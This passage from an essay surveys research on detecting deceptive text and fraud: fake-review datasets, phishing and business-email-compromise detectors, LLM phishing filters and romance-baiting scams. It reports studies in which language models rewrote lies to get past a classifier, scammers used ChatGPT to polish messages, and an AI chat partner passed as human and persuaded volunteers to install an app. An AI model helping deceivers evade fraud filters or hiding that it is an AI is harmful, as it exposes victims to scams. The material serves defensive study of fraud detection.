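The averages may still be too high, as one widely used collection shows. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott and colleagues (2011) assembled 400 genuine hotel reviews and 400 fake ones, and found that human judges were roughly no better than chance at telling them apart. About a quarter of the studies that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used this collection or its sequel. The genuine reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowd workers, so a program can score well partly by learning how the two groups write.

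Ott and colleagues also found that fake reviews resemble imaginative writing and genuine ones resemble informative writing. That difference probably does reflect lying, since someone who never stayed at the hotel has to make up the stay. It is less useful for detecting the courier scam, because the scammer can copy a real courier's message and change only the link.

On average, classifiers lost 4.7 points of accuracy when researchers tested them on a new dataset. Some did far worse. Loconte and colleagues cite a program that could spot false opinions but did no better than chance on false statements about what people intended to do. *UNIDECOR* (2023), which put many deception datasets into one format, likewise found that most classifiers did worse outside the dataset they were trained on. For two sets of messages from deception games, F1 was 0 even though accuracy was 77% and 95%. A program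 that never flags a lie would get such scores when lies are rare.

Shahriar, Mukherjee and Gnawali (2021), in *A Domain-Independent Holistic Approach to Deception Detection*, are more optimistic. They trained one system on several kinds of deception, reported 93% overall accuracy, and suggested that deceptive texts may share a universal pattern. But their data includes fake news, Twitter rumours and spam, where topic and format may be enough to identify many of the deceptive texts. Detecting kinds of deception that a system has trained on is also easier than detecting a new kind.

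### Lies rewritten to pass

Language models can now help liars reword their stories. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) had a language model rewrite 262 invented stories about people's lives and mixed them with 243 true ones. A word-counting classifier was 64% accurate on the original stories. Its accuracy fell to 51% when the rewrites were meant to fool it, but was still 63% when they were meant to fool human readers.

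Human readers showed the same pattern. Those who judged only how detailed a story was could tell true stories from invented ones slightly better than chance. They lost this ability when the rewriting was meant to fool people, but kept it when the rewriting was meant to fool the classifier.

A scammer has to get past a filter and then persuade a person. In this study, rewrites that fooled the classifier didn't fool human readers, and vice versa. That gives defenders some hope, but Kleinberg and colleagues didn't test a version aimed at both. The rewrites also lost little of the original meaning. Other readers rated how well each story followed from a summary of the event, and the rewrites scored 3.8 out of 5, against 3.9 for the originals.

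*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a language model in a follow-up with 501 rewriting attempts. Each had up to ten tries per story and saw the classifier's verdict after every try. The language model got 91% of lies past the classifier, while people managed 53%. When trying to make true stories look false, people succeeded 52% of the time and the language model only 4%. The model's rewriting seems to make any story look more truthful, so polishing messages with a chatbot probably adds little risk that this kind of classifier will flag honest people, but makes it much easier for liars to avoid detection.

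A fraudulent email gives a detector more to look for than these stories, which only had to be believed. The email also has to get its reader to do something, such as open a page or pay an invoice.

### Nineteen attacks in 370 million emails

Spear-phishing is fraud by email aimed at chosen people, often to steal their passwords. In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) looked for it in about 370 million emails from nearly four years at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which knew of only seven successful attacks. Earlier detectors that examined headers and text had false-positive rates of at least 1%, which would have meant at least 3.7 million false alarms.

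Their own detector never saw the body of an email. It works from records of who sent each message, where its links lead, and how often people at the laboratory had dealt with that sender or website before. When an employee clicks on a link, the detector compares the click with others from the past month:

score(E) = the number of other clicks X for which E is at least as suspicious as X on every feature

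A click that is odd in only one way gets a low score. For example, someone who works from a distant city logs in from a place where few colleagues do, but does so every week. The detector raises an alert if the click would have ranked among the most suspicious of the past month, with the cutoff set for ten alerts a day.

The detector caught 17 of 19 attack campaigns and wrongly flagged about 0.004% of emails. Three standard methods for finding unusual events, given the same information, would have needed between 91 and 2,455 alerts a day to catch as many. The 17 out of 19 somewhat overstates the detector's performance, because the researchers found 12 of the campaigns by checking alerts from versions of it. The detector caught six of the seven attacks the laboratory already knew about and missed one that used a page hosted on Dropbox, because the link inherited Dropbox's good reputation.

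Cidon and colleagues later reported that only about one alert in 500 was a real attack. The laboratory's analysts could still clear a month's alerts in 15 minutes. They dismissed 98% of them in about two seconds each, after looking at the subject line, the sender and the link. A few words of text were therefore enough to rule out most false alarms once the records had narrowed 370 million emails to a handful a day.

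The detector reacts to a click, which may be too late to protect the password. Ho and colleagues calculate that if it showed a warning page first, a typical employee would have seen two such warnings in nearly four years.

### Fraud without a link

Some fraudulent emails contain no link for a detector to check. In business email compromise, an attacker poses as a manager or colleague, often to have money sent to the wrong account. Cidon, Gavish and colleagues (2019) examined 3,000 such attacks in *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* and found that 60% contained no link. About 47% asked for a bank transfer. Another 12% only tried to start a conversation, for instance by asking whether the recipient was free for something urgent, which real managers also ask every day.

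Cidon and colleagues built a two-stage detector for the security company Barracuda Networks, which sells it. The first stage uses past email to judge whether the sender is impersonating an employee, for example by using a familiar name with an unfamiliar address. If the first stage flags the email, the second examines the text and any links.

| | Precision | Harmless emails flagged | Attacks caught |
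|---|---|---|---|
| Sender check alone | 11.7% | 1 in 6,300 | 100% |
| Sender check, then content check | 98.2% | 1 in 5.3 million | 96.9% |

Checking the content cut false alarms from about seven or eight per attack to one for every 55 attacks. This is some of the strongest evidence for reading the words, but the content check only had to separate impostors from the few honest people who looked like them, such as employees writing from a personal address. Fewer than one email in 50,000 was an attack. If a content check ran on all mail, caught 97% of attacks and wrongly flagged one harmless email in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

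The detection rate in the first row is perfect largely because of how Cidon and colleagues labelled the attacks. They found them by searching for emails that appeared to impersonate an employee, so they would have missed other kinds. Among five customers who had reported missed attacks, the detector caught 60 attacks and missed five. In two of the missed emails, the sender posed as someone outside the company, and in a third the sender used only a job title. In the other two, the detector identified the impersonation but classified the text as harmless. Another attack got through in testing because the sender asked about gift cards, which no attacker in the training data had done.

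Checking the sender's name and address doesn't help when the attacker has taken over a real employee's account. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) describes a detector for phishing sent from such accounts. The detector found hundreds of real cases, with fewer than four false positives per million emails sent by employees. Cidon and colleagues suggest other possible signs of a hijacked account, such as a login from an unusual place or a burst of emails to colleagues the employee rarely writes to.

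### Language models as phishing filters

A language model can interpret an email's meaning without training on past fraud, so it might need fewer records. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models and reported accuracy of up to 95%. The results of its tests in four languages were less favourable. The table shows how often each model flagged harmless emails.

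| Language | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.0% | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Bangla | 12.9% | 30.6% | 44.1% |
| Chinese | 14.1% | 17.1% | 44.7% |
| Hindi | 14.1% | 24.7% | 41.2% |

The models caught between 89% and 100% of the phishing emails in every language, but these percentages are consistent with a test of only nine phishing emails and 170 harmless ones, so the detection rates are very uncertain. The false-positive rates are more reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged about 13 times as many harmless emails in Bangla as in English, so a bank that used it would have treated Bangla speakers much worse for reasons unrelated to their intent.

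Even in English, Claude Sonnet 4 would be hard to use on ordinary mail. About one email in 20 in the test was phishing, and at that rate two-thirds of the model's English alarms were correct. If phishing were as rare as the impersonation attacks that Cidon and colleagues studied, about one alarm in 1,300 would be correct. All three models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better.

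AI-written fraud lacks some of the older clues, such as clumsy grammar. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that AI-written phishing is closer in meaning to legitimate email than older phishing is. Detectors may still work, because emails with similar meanings can differ in the one sentence that matters. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey, describes a 2024 study in which AI-written phishing that appeared to come from inside an organisation was as effective as emails written by communications professionals.

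Researchers who test detectors on AI-written fraud can easily introduce a new shortcut. Adjei and Ayivor (2025), in *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency*, compared two detectors of business email compromise on 7,990 emails. The legitimate emails came from real companies and an AI system wrote the fraudulent ones, so a detector could do well by recognising machine-written prose. Such a detector would flag an honest employee who drafts emails with a chatbot and miss a criminal who writes his own.

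### Scams that begin as friendship

In romance-baiting, a scammer spends weeks or months becoming someone's friend or partner online, then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of them low-level workers who had been trafficked. The workers described three stages: finding a target, building trust and taking the money. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked only on the first two. Once a victim trusted them, these workers had to hand the conversation to a manager.

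An author's aim is harder to define when one person plans a fraud and another writes the messages. The person typing a friendly message may be copying a script under threat of violence, and may want only to avoid punishment. The person who plans to defraud the reader may not have written any of the messages so far.

AI companies see an even smaller part of the fraud. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies. The companies can learn almost nothing about a user's motive from a request to make a message sound warmer.

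Gressel and colleagues then tested whether three widely used content filters would detect such a scam before anyone mentioned money. They had a language model write 250 dialogues based on scammers' playbooks because, for ethical reasons, they didn't send victims' real conversations to the filters. Each dialogue covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Human experts checked 40% of the dialogues. A dialogue counted as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

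| Dialogues flagged | LlamaGuard 3 | OpenAI's moderation service | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting, before money | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Gressel and colleagues examined the flagged romance-baiting dialogues and counted every flag as a false positive, which gives a detection rate of zero. In one case, OpenAI's service classed a fond joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. This rule is stricter than the one most studies use, which would normally count any flag on these dialogues as a success because all of them were scams. Under the usual rule, OpenAI's service flagged 47 times as many scam dialogues as ordinary chats. But a dialogue of more than 200 turns gives a filter many chances to flag something by mistake, so if the ordinary chats were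 shorter, length could explain much of the difference.

The zero also partly reflects the choice of filters. OpenAI's and Google's tools check for abuse and toxic language, and they missed every tax scam too. LlamaGuard 3 recognises blunt fraud and failed only when the messages became friendly. None of the filters evaluated a conversation as a whole.

### What a whole conversation adds

A scam that looks innocent in each message might still be visible in the sequence. If Lᵢ is how many times as common message i is among scammers as among honest people, given everything said before it, then

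odds after n messages = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Suppose each message is 2% more common among scammers than among other users. After 250 messages, the odds of a scam have risen by a factor of 1.02²⁵⁰, or about 141, so an initial chance of 1 in 10,000 has become about 1.4%. That is too low to accuse anyone, but it might justify a closer look.

Some of the practices insiders described should raise L above 1. Workers had to learn a target's job, family background and investment experience within the first few conversations, then move the chat to an encrypted app. Honest people on dating sites also ask about jobs and switch apps, so each step is weak evidence on its own, but fewer of them probably take all the steps in the same order.

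*AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) tested several safety models on complete scam conversations. The best, MD-Judge, had an F1 of 0.90 on one dataset and missed only 4.5% of the scams, which implies that about 15% of the conversations it flagged were not scams. But a complete conversation includes the request for money, so this result doesn't show that the model could have detected the scams earlier.

*PreScam* (2026) tests earlier detection more directly. It turns 177,989 reports from the public into 11,573 structured scam records and asks models to predict, from the opening of a conversation, what the scammer will do next and whether the scam is nearing its end. The models picked up some cues but struggled to follow how the manipulation developed.

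*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes another detector, which keeps a running summary so that it can connect a new message with much earlier ones. Its benchmark has only 12 romance scams, with a median of 14 turns, so it can't show whether the method would work on scams that last several weeks. The harmless conversations have a median of eight turns, so the detector could again use length as a shortcut. Many of the real scam transcripts available to researchers come from people who knew they were talking to a scammer and played along, and real victims would probably write differently.

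Hindsight can make the opening of a scam look more suspicious than it was. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI system. A few had brief doubts, but nearly all of these volunteers decided the partner was human. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it. People who label old scam conversations already know the outcome, and may mark signs nobody could have used at the time.

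### Whether the request comes early enough

Defenders of text classifiers can reply that a fraudster must eventually ask for money or a password, just as Graham's spammer must mention the product. In many scams, this happens early enough for a filter to act. Fake tax demands contain a threat almost from the start, and LlamaGuard 3 caught nearly all of them. In business email compromise, an attacker who opens with small talk usually asks for the transfer after the first reply, so a filter that checks every message can still act before the victim sends the money.

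In romance-baiting, the worst losses come some time after the first request. Victims start with small investments, see fake profits and can often withdraw some real money, which persuades them to invest much more. A warning at the first mention of investing could therefore save most of the money, though it would come after weeks of false affection. Scammers would also have wasted their labour, and some might give up if the work became unprofitable, as in the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues. Automation would weaken that deterrent, although insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI models.

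The request for money, however, may not look like one. Scammers introduce their supposed financial expertise gradually, as a kind of mentoring, and the victim sends money to what looks like a trading site instead of to the partner. In text, the mentoring can closely resemble a friend's honest enthusiasm for an investment. It is fraud because the site is fake, and someone has to check the site to find that out.

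The week-long experiment included a harmless version of this request. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install an app. The AI partner persuaded 46% of volunteers and the human partner 18%. The conversations followed the pattern of a scam, but the apps were safe and the researchers meant no harm, so a classifier that correctly recognized the pattern would still have been wrong to infer malicious intent. The experiment was small, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing savings, but the results suggest how much trust a warning might have to overcome by the time a scammer makes the request.

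Someone also has to be able to read the request. A dating site can no longer read the conversation once it moves to an encrypted app. An AI company that helped write the friendly messages may never see the request, because experienced human operators take over for the final stage. Software on the victim's phone could read everything, but it would also have to read every genuine romantic conversation.
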